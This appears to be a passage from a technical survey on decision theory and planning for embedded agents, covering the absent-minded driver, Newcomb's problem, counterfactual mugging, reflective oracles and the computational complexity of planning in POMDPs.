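Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and plans to continue at both exits. On reaching an exit, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 from continuing. The driver knew in advance that they would reach an exit, and has the same preferences as before, but now wants to abandon the plan.

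The problem remains if the driver can randomise. With p = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver now chooses a new probability p′ for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6(4p′ − 3p′²) + 0.4(4 − 3p′).

Keeping p′ = 2/3 gives 1.6, while p′ = 1/3 gives 1.8. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both exits gets only 1 on average. The calculation is misleading because 0.6 assumes that the driver used the old plan at the first exit, and a driver who changes the plan at every exit would have changed it there too.

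Piccione and Rubinstein find that p = 4/9 is the only probability the driver would not want to change in this way. As a plan, however, it has an expected payoff of only 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no inconsistency, although the driver must consider different things when planning and when acting. According to Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, this reply rests on two claims. The driver controls only the action at the current exit, and knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other one. So the driver should assume that p = 2/3 at the other exit and compare the two actions at this one:

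- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The driver is indifferent between leaving and continuing, so has no reason to deviate. For any p, leaving is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). These are equal only at p = 2/3, so no other plan passes the test.

Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should treat a change of action as a one-off that is no evidence of what the driver will do in identical circumstances later. They also think the paradox is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. No plan then passes the test. A driver who always continues would rather leave, while one who always leaves must be at the first exit and would rather continue.

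A blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* suggests that the driver could work out the best plan again at each exit and follow it. This would solve the practical problem, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the best initial plan is the right rule of behaviour. But it doesn't explain why a driver at an exit, who cares about the result and has a belief about where they are, should ignore that belief.

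### Two ways to form the belief

The belief of 0.6 comes from counting visits. If the driver repeated the journey many times, 60% of all visits to an exit would be to the first one. Another method is to count journeys and divide each journey's original probability equally among the exits it reaches. With p = 2/3, one third of journeys reach only the first exit and two thirds reach both, so the probability of being at the first exit is ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔.

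Tewolde and colleagues call these methods generalised thirding and generalised double halving. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking. Thirders say the probability that the coin landed on the side with one waking is 1/3, while halvers say it is 1/2.

The driver's choice depends on this belief and on how much the driver thinks the current decision settles. For each combination, the table gives the probability of continuing that the driver would not want to change, and the value of that probability as a plan.

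| What the current decision settles | Counting visits | Counting journeys |
|---|---|---|
| This exit only | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| This exit and any later one | 4/9, worth 1.19 | 1/2, worth 1.25 |
| Both exits, including an earlier one | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |

Two combinations lead to the best plan. In the first row, the driver counts visits and uses causal decision theory, which considers only what the current action can cause. In the last row, the driver counts journeys and uses evidential decision theory, which treats the current choice as evidence of what the driver does at the other exit. Tewolde and colleagues explain that the best plan passes both tests in every problem of this kind.

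Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend the figure of 0.53. They argue that seeing an exit gives the driver new information, because it rules out that the driver has already left at the first one. They also show that a driver who follows any other policy can be led to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Using 0.53 avoids this loss but earns about 0.06 less per journey than the best plan.

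An agent can also lose money on average when its beliefs and decision theory don't match. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a journey that passes one decision point if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. An agent that counts journeys gives probability ½ to being on the heads route, so it accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. But on tails it accepts the bet twice and loses $2, so it loses an average of $0.45 per journey. It would refuse the bet if it took both acceptances into account.

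A bet's value can change during the journey even if the best plan doesn't. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a passenger who buys a $30 lottery ticket at every opportunity gets one ticket and no prize with probability ½, two tickets and no prize with probability ¼, and two tickets and two $100 prizes with probability ¼. Buying every time therefore gains $5 on average. Yet a single ticket, judged at the start, wins with probability ¼, so it loses $5 on average. The winning route offers two chances to buy, so a ticket is a better bet when the passenger has just been offered one than it was at the start.

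### How hard it is to find the best policy

An agent with perfect recall can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of its decision tree. With imperfect recall, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, such as the driver's 4p − 3p². Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues prove that every polynomial in such probabilities is the expected payoff in some problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial, and it remains NP-hard even if the agent can't tell any of its decision points apart and never makes more than three decisions.

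*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard even without absent-mindedness, which means being unable to tell whether one has already faced the current decision. Some forms of forgetting are easier to handle, such as A-loss recall, in which, roughly speaking, the agent forgets only its own past actions. Gimbert and colleagues extend the known efficient methods to problems that take this form after the order of actions is changed. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) excludes absent-mindedness by assuming that players always know how many actions have taken place, which would be enough for the absent-minded driver to get home every time.

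Because the best policy is so hard to find, researchers often look for policies that pass the test of Aumann and colleagues, in which no change at a single decision point helps. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these are exactly the policies that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, so methods that climb the slope of the payoff function can find them approximately. But such policies can be poor. In one of their examples, the agent's expected payoff is

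5 · P(L) · P(R) · P(X) + P(R) · P(Y),

where it chooses among L, C and R in one situation, which it may face twice, and between X and Y in another. Always choosing C and X passes the test but earns 0, because reaching the payoff of 5 takes both an L and an R. Choosing R and Y passes the stricter test, in which the agent changes its rule for a whole situation at once, but earns only 1. The best policy chooses L and R with equal probability and then X, which earns 5/4.

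Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compared methods on 61 problems, including some in which an agent can't tell whether it is in a simulated test or the real world. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes did so only on tiny problems. Regret matching favours actions in proportion to how much the agent would have gained by taking them. It was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods at finding policies that pass the single-change test, and its policies were at least as good, though it doesn't guarantee the best one.

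## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

In the absent-minded driver's problem, the driver follows the same policy at two exits, so changing the plan at one exit also changes it at the other. A similar link arises when someone else predicts the policy. The fish dealer in the first section, for example, cuts the price after predicting that the skipper will follow the weather plan. The usual environment rule μ cannot describe this dealer, because the dealer reacts to a plan that the skipper has not yet carried out.

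Ordinary experiments may not reveal how an environment reacts to an agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving probably does better because it prevents accidents. But if the maker then has every car drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Trips take longer than expected from the experiment, and some of the safety benefit is lost.

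### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

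Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice can cause, and the choice can't change what is already in the box. If the box is full with probability x, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000x and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes whatever x is.

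A third approach compares whole policies. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor knows p and fills the box with probability p. The policy is worth

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to one-box.

Bell and colleagues point out that the version in which the predictor has a fixed accuracy of 99% is an ordinary MDP if the agent can't randomise unpredictably, because the reward then depends only on the action. The problem no longer fits the standard model when the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which action it will draw. They think this version is more realistic for software, since anyone with the source code may be able to work out the probabilities.

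### Newcomblike decision processes

A Newcomblike decision process (NDP) is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ) like an MDP, except that the transition rule T(s′ | s, a, π) and the reward R(s, a, s′, π) also depend on the policy π. An MDP is the special case in which T and R do not depend on π. The other parties in an NDP can react in any way, whereas game theory usually assumes that they act in their own interests.

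*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses a related definition, in which parts of the environment, called dependants, follow policies that are functions of the agent's policy. An exact copy is a dependant whose policy equals the agent's, so the absent-minded driver can be modelled as having a copy at each exit. The paper is about whether causal reasoning, combined with suitable beliefs about the agent's position, can justify the policy that is best when chosen in advance.

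If T and R change continuously with the policy, an NDP has an optimal policy for every starting distribution. That policy may have to randomise, even though the agent sees the state and remembers everything. In Death in Damascus, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. The agent gets a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. If the agent stays with probability p and Death goes to Damascus with probability p, the expected reward is 20p(1 − p). The maximum is 5, at p = ½, and the expected reward is 0 if the agent always chooses the same city.

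The Bellman optimality equation also fails in NDPs. It compares actions while holding everything else fixed, but changing how often the agent takes one action can change the value of every action.

### When the best policy is not ratifiable

A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is best when the environment is responding to that same policy. Bell and colleagues test this condition on a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller rewards. One-boxing gives 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing gives 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty. The predictor again fills the box with probability p.

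| Probability p of one-boxing | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| ½ | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The policy's value is 5 + 5p, so always one-boxing is best. But two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which has the lowest value.

The skipper and the dealer show the same conflict in a milder form. Suppose the skipper follows the weather plan with probability p and otherwise stays inshore, and the dealer knows p and cuts the price with probability p. Staying inshore is worth 6. The weather plan is worth 8 at the normal price and 4.4 after a cut, or 8 − 3.6p on average. The whole policy is therefore worth

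6(1 − p) + p(8 − 3.6p) = 6 + 2p − 3.6p².

This is highest at p = 5/18, where it is about 6.28. At that point the weather plan is worth 7, so a skipper who compares the two actions will want to go out more often. The actions are equally good only at p = 5/9, which is the ratifiable policy. That policy is worth 6, the same as staying inshore every day.

The best policy can also be ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, both cities are worth 5 when the agent chooses each with probability 1/2, so it has no reason to prefer either.

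### What value-based learners can converge to

Value-based learners, such as Q-learning agents, mostly take the action with the highest estimated value. In finite MDPs, they can learn an optimal policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner converges to a policy in an NDP, that policy must be ratifiable in every state it keeps visiting.

If the policy converges, so do the environment's reactions, and the agent's estimates approach the true values of actions under that policy. If one action were better than those the agent was taking, its estimated value would eventually be higher and the agent would switch to it. The theorem requires that the estimates become accurate once the policy converges, and that the probability of choosing a clearly inferior action goes to zero. Q-learning meets the first condition in continuous NDPs if it keeps trying every action and uses suitable learning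 rates.

Therefore, no such learner can converge to one-boxing in the version above. Two-boxing gives 5 more reward whenever the learner tries it, so the learner moves towards two-boxing. As it does so, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner's reward falls from about 10 to about 5.

Every continuous NDP has at least one ratifiable policy, but some have several with different values. Suppose the agent plays a game against an opponent who uses the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability ⅓ are all ratifiable. Their expected rewards are 2, 1 and ⅔ respectively, so a learner may settle on always choosing B and get half the reward it would get from always choosing A.

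A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so such a learner could keep one-boxing because it has stopped trying two-boxing. The skipper's best policy fails even this condition, because it uses two actions with different values, 7 and 6.

### Learners that never settle

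Some learners cannot converge. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except with a small probability ε. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy agent can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. Even if it spends half its time in each, it does much worse than an agent that tosses a coin at every step, because Death can predict which city it currently favours. At ε = 0.01, it earns 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 per step, while the coin-tossing agent earns 5.

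A softmax agent can mix actions more gradually. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a temperature that falls over time. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which this also fails. Each action earns more if the agent often takes the next action in a cycle, so the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. But close to that mixture, each action also gets a bonus that grows with its own probability, so any small imbalance reinforces itself. Bell and colleagues prove that the agent's policy almost surely never converges.

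In experiments, softmax agents often did converge. One experiment used a modified version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives 5 instead of 0, so fleeing with probability ⅔ is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. The agents reliably found this policy within 5,000 steps if the temperature fell slowly enough.

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the agent's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. Always playing rock would lead only to draws, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. Playing each move with equal probability is ratifiable but has an expected reward of −3 per round. Neither softmax nor ε-greedy agents settled on a policy in five runs each, and the ε-greedy agents switched between moves at longer and longer intervals. Bell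 and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent converges in this game.

A learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. But there are many more policies than actions, and it isn't clear how practical the approach is for large problems.

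### An agent that scores whole policies

Aryal and colleagues tested a policy-level agent on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box always contained $1, and the opaque box contained $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α expected one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At α = 1 this probability equals p, and at α = 0.5 it is ½ whatever the agent does. The policy's value is ten times this probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes the value by 20α − 11. The agent should therefore one-box if α is above 0.55 and two-box if it is below. For example, with an accuracy of 0.8, one-boxing is worth 8 and two-boxing is worth 3.

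The infra-Bayesian agent calculated the value of each policy on a grid and followed the best one. Over 1,000 episodes, it consistently chose the optimal policy on both sides of the threshold. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in the game with options A and B.

The experiment is a weak test of infra-Bayesianism because the agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to which it could apply a worst-case rule. It succeeded because it compared policies, and an agent that maximised ordinary expected value over the same grid would have made the same choices.

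### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent acts without seeing the prediction's result. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a harder case. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of this game when Omega reports that the coin landed tails.

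| Policy | After heads | After tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by $4,950. After tails, paying loses $100 and brings nothing in return.

This breaks the principle of optimality, under which the best plan stays best at every later point it reaches. The proof relied on the assumption that improving what the agent does after one history leaves its rewards after other histories unchanged. Here, refusing after tails adds ½ × 100 = 50 to the policy's value, but it also removes the prize after heads, which subtracts ½ × 10,000 = 5,000.

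According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing to pay. Evidential reasoning favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the choice is evidence about what the box contains, but an agent that has seen tails already knows it won't get the prize. Updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that was best before the observation, recommends paying.

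### For and against the advance view

The main argument for paying is that the agent would have committed to it if it had known about the game. Nesov mentions a contract that would cost the agent $1,000 if it refused. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader argues that an agent able to rewrite its own program would make itself pay in such situations, so it would not keep, on review, a decision rule that refuses. Another thinks that "What would you do?" and "What would you commit to doing?" should always have the same answer.

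Paying looks even better in a variant of the game where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while one that always refuses gets nothing. This supports the advance view less than it seems to, because an agent that expects to make the same choice after heads and tails can treat paying as evidence that it will get the prize, without caring about the result that didn't occur.

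The case for refusing is that the agent now knows something its earlier self did not. One commenter objects that committing before a toss and paying after it are different acts, so they call for different calculations. To emphasise the loss, Nesov supposes that the agent will never meet Omega again and that the coin was always going to land tails. People's intuitions also depend on the framing, according to LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people favour paying if Omega is a regular part of the world and often makes such offers.

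The advance view also depends on which observations the agent takes into account when it evaluates policies. Suppose the agent might instead meet a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If it meets the rival with probability x, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − x) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000x, so paying is better only if x is below about 0.33. Ruling out the rival because the agent has in fact met Omega relies on an observation. The theory then needs a reason for the agent to use that observation while ignoring that the coin landed tails.

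These difficulties matter less for a designer who chooses the agent's program before the coin toss. If the designer expects to meet only Omega, a program that pays is worth $4,950 more in expectation than one that refuses. The main disagreement is about an agent that never had the chance to choose in advance.

### Agents that try to predict one another

An agent that lives among other learning agents faces real predictors. The others are trying to predict a world that includes the agent, so their behaviour depends on what they expect it to do. To predict their behaviour, the agent has to model their expectations about it.

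A Bayesian agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the policies the other agents follow. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayes-optimal agents with a grain of truth play a known game repeatedly, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can gain by changing only its own policy. The difficulty is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

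*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small set of policies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy in the set cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever. An agent that believes its opponent follows one of these policies does best to follow one itself. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the set.

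Adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that enlarging the first agent's set changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may then be missing from the enlarged set. AIXI has the same problem, because none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains another AIXI.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Given a program and a number p, the oracle must answer "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and "no" if it outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, the oracle can answer at random.

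The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, where the oracle is allowed to randomise. This solution resembles the even mixture in Death in Damascus.

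Leike and colleagues consider all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. They prove that this class includes every computable environment, as well as environments containing Bayes-optimal agents whose priors cover the same class. Each agent's prior therefore contains a grain of truth about the others. A program that keeps revising its answers can approximate some reflective oracle, in the same weak sense that a program can approximate AIXI.

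A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents must learn the rules of the game. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose heads or tails, and the first wins if they match. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But with dogmatic priors, each is convinced that departing from its pattern would bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither does. Thompson sampling avoids this because it explores enough to discover the error. Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents use it, the probability that each is playing almost a best response tends to 1.

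### Agents that also predict themselves

In these results, a best response is defined with the other agents' policies held fixed. This is the wrong comparison for an agent facing an exact copy of itself, because the copy's policy changes with its own. Suppose each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + p, so the best policy is to cooperate. But if the other copy's policy is held fixed, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating at every p, so only defection is ratifiable, just as only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem.

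*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the agent's hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about "universes", which predict the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent updates its beliefs on all three. Its action can therefore be evidence about other agents, even though it doesn't influence their simultaneous choices.

For example, suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it and its copy each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises to 0.9, and it expects its copy to cooperate with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If it defects, this probability is 0.18. Cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so it cooperates. An agent that learned nothing from its own action would expect its copy to cooperate half the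 time, and would defect.

The result depends on the agent's uncertainty. If the agent were sure of either universe, it would learn nothing more about its copy from its own choice, and defecting would again be worth 1 more.

The paper proves that if the agent's prior gives positive probability to the true universe, its predictions of its own actions and of what follows them converge to the truth. This condition is unusual because the true universe contains the agent, so changing the agent's prior can change which universe is the true one. To show that the condition can be met, the paper constructs a predictor, the "reflective universal inductor", whose hypotheses include every computable universe and universes with agents that use the predictor. It proves that a universal prior always links the agent's policy with its environment, because universes with similar agents take less information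 to describe.

Under the same condition, groups of these agents come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate or get the highest reward available. These agents also judge each action from their current history, so they would refuse to pay after tails in counterfactual mugging.

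## How the complexity of an environment is measured

Some of the environments described so far are easy to plan in, and others are nearly impossible to plan in. The difficulty of planning is one measure of an environment's complexity. Two others are how much can be learned about the environment from its best policy and how long its description is. These measures can rank environments differently.

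Suppose an agent may play one of a million slot machines, each with a known average payout. Describing this environment takes a list of a million numbers, but planning takes a single pass through the list. If every machine was equally likely to be the best, learning which one is best gives log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits of information. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

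Now suppose the agent has to open a lock by setting 1,000 switches so that they satisfy 4,000 rules, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 17 is down, or switch 40 is up". The rules take up far less space than the million payouts, but no known method quickly finds a working setting for every such lock. Describing a working setting can take up to 1,000 bits, but so can describing the best policy in an MDP with 1,000 states and two actions, which is easy to solve.

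### How much computation planning takes

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a polynomial in that length, such as its cube. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, the question of whether any setting opens a given combination lock is in NP if a computer can quickly test a proposed setting. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input.

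NP contains P, and PSPACE contains NP. Most researchers believe that each class is strictly larger than the one it contains. A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

Planning fits this scheme when it is posed as a yes-or-no question. Given tables of an environment's rules, a number of steps and a number B, is there a policy worth at least B? In the right-hand column below, the agent faces a finite list of environments, and the policy must be worth at least B in the worst of them.

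| What the agent sees | One environment | Worst of several environments |
|---|---|---|
| The state (MDP) | In P | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing (blind MDP) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At each step, either the state or nothing | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Observations, with nothing random after the start | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

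Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis published the result for ordinary POMDPs in 1987. Bovy and colleagues added several of the other entries in October 2026.

MDPs are easy to solve because the agent can work backwards from the last step. With 100 states, 100 actions and 100 steps, this takes about 100⁴, or 100 million, multiplications. In a blind MDP, a policy is a list of actions, one per step. Checking a list is quick, but there are exponentially many lists. A policy for a POMDP can be too large to write down, because it needs an action for every possible history. A computer can still find the best policy's value by exploring the tree of histories one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each, which is why the problem is in PSPACE.

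The problems in the middle rows are easier than general POMDPs because their policies are compact. If the agent sees either the state or nothing, a policy only has to depend on the last state the agent saw, when the agent saw it, and the current time. If nothing is random after the start, each starting state leads to only one history, so a policy has no more branches than the environment has states.

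The right-hand column depends on what kind of model results when the agent doesn't know which environment is the true one. If the true environment is drawn at random from several blind MDPs, the result is a larger blind MDP, but if it is drawn from several MDPs, the result is a POMDP. Bovy and colleagues show that very little uncertainty is enough to cause this jump in complexity. Planning is already PSPACE-complete when the environments have the same transitions and rewards and differ only in the label the agent sees in each state.

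### Turning a lock into a planning problem

Planning in blind MDPs can be proved NP-hard by showing that a fast planner could also open every lock. The environment picks one of the lock's 4,000 rules at random and hides it. At step i, the agent sets switch i up or down. If that setting satisfies the hidden rule, the state changes to "safe" and stays there. After the last switch, the agent receives a reward of −1 unless the state is "safe".

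A setting that obeys all the rules is worth exactly 0, and one that breaks any rule is worth at most −1/4,000. Some policy is therefore worth at least 0 exactly when the lock has a working setting. The translation is quick because the environment needs about four million states, one for each pair of a rule and a step. The fully observed version is easy because an agent that could see the hidden rule would only have to satisfy that one.

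The proof for POMDPs uses a harder lock, on which some of the switches are set at random while the agent watches. The agent avoids all losses only if it has a good response to every combination of random settings. This is a version of QSAT, a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Bovy and colleagues use the same construction to show that occasional glimpses of the state do not make exact planning easier. Suppose that at each step the agent sees the true state with probability ½ and otherwise gets its usual observation. It might never see the state, so it still needs a perfect plan to avoid any loss, and a value of exactly 0 is as hard to achieve as before. But over 1,000 steps, the probability of never seeing the state is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so this proof of hardness works only if even a tiny error is unacceptable.

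### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy with a value of at least B, even if the agent discounts rewards. With discounting, the agent can still find a nearly optimal policy by planning for a fixed number of steps and ignoring later rewards, which discounting makes negligible.

Planning for more steps gives tighter bounds on the best value. If this value is above or below B, the bounds will eventually exclude B. If it is exactly B, the bounds keep tightening around B without ever proving that the two are equal, and no algorithm can recognise every case of equality.

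Without discounting, even approximation can fail. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) considers agents that only have to reach a target eventually. In one of its examples, an agent that sees nothing can wait or commit. Suppose each wait has a probability of ½ of making the way permanently safe. Committing leads to the target if the way is safe and is fatal otherwise, so after k waits it succeeds with probability 1 − (½)ᵏ. By waiting longer, the agent can bring this probability as close to 1 as it likes, but it can never reach 1, so there is no best policy.

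The table shows how hard it is to answer three questions about such problems. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, contains problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

| Can the agent reach the target with … | Any policy | A fixed amount of memory |
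|---|---|---|
| probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| probability as close to 1 as one likes? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| at least some given probability? | Undecidable, even approximately | ∃ℝ-complete |

Polynomials appear here, as in problems with imperfect recall, because an agent with limited memory uses the same probabilities at many points in a run. Bovy and colleagues find a similar effect when policies may depend only on the time and the latest observation. Planning is then NP-complete in one POMDP and ∃ℝ-complete when the policy is judged by its worst result across several. Such an agent never needs to randomise in a single POMDP, so one can write down its policy exactly, but across several it may have to randomise with probabilities that may be hard to write exactly.

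### Environments that give enough away

These results describe the worst case, so researchers look for conditions that exclude it. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent keeps learning its exact state. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the agent learns its exact state infinitely often with probability 1, whatever it does. The agent has a yes-or-no goal, such as visiting a charging station again and again, and must achieve it with probability 1.

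Belly and colleagues' method keeps a list of the states the agent might be in and ignores how probable each one is. There are finitely many such lists, so they can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP. In general, ignoring the probabilities loses too much information. Suppose an agent that sees nothing moves from state X to state Y with probability ½ at each step and then stays in Y. The list is "X or Y" after one step and still "X or Y" after a hundred, when the agent is almost certainly in Y. When a revelation shortens the list to one state, the probabilities add no information. Belly and colleagues prove that revelations make some goals decidable that are undecidable in general. But revelations can be rare. In one of their examples, an environment with n + 2 states can't produce one before step 2ⁿ − 1.

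In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues proposed a different condition for sums of rewards. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from only the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. In the tiger problem, a sound correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time, so an environment with observations this accurate is 0.85-decodable. If no observation could come from more than four states, guessing at random among the possible states is right with probability at least ¼, so the environment is ¼-decodable.

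With ρ = ½, ten guesses in a row are all wrong less than one time in a thousand. The agent can therefore assume that one of its recent guesses was right. If it knew which one, it could forget everything before that step and calculate its belief from there. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each recent step. Rounding these few probabilities leaves far fewer cases to consider than rounding a belief over all the states.

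For a fixed ρ and a fixed margin of error, the computing time is quasipolynomial. It grows roughly like K raised to a multiple of log K, where K is the size of the problem. At K = 1,000, K to the power log₂ K is about 10³⁰, which is far smaller than 2 to the power K, about 10³⁰¹, but still far from practical. Under a common assumption about how hard locks like the one above are to open, no algorithm for this class can do substantially better. In a blind MDP with S states, the time bound is exponential again, because the guesser can do no better than ρ = 1/S.

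An environment that shows its state half the time is ½-decodable. Exact planning in such an environment can be PSPACE-hard, but nearly optimal planning takes only quasipolynomial time, at least when the agent can determine the rewards from its observations.

### How much the best policy reveals

A policy can be easy to compute and still carry a lot of information about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate exactly how much someone who knows nothing about an MDP's transition probabilities would learn about the environment from being told which policy is optimal.

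Let the MDP have n states and m actions, with a reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in all of them. The observer's prior must be symmetric between actions, so that swapping the names of two actions in any state leaves it unchanged. A uniform prior over all transition probabilities has this property. There are mⁿ deterministic stationary policies, and learning which one is optimal gives

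log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

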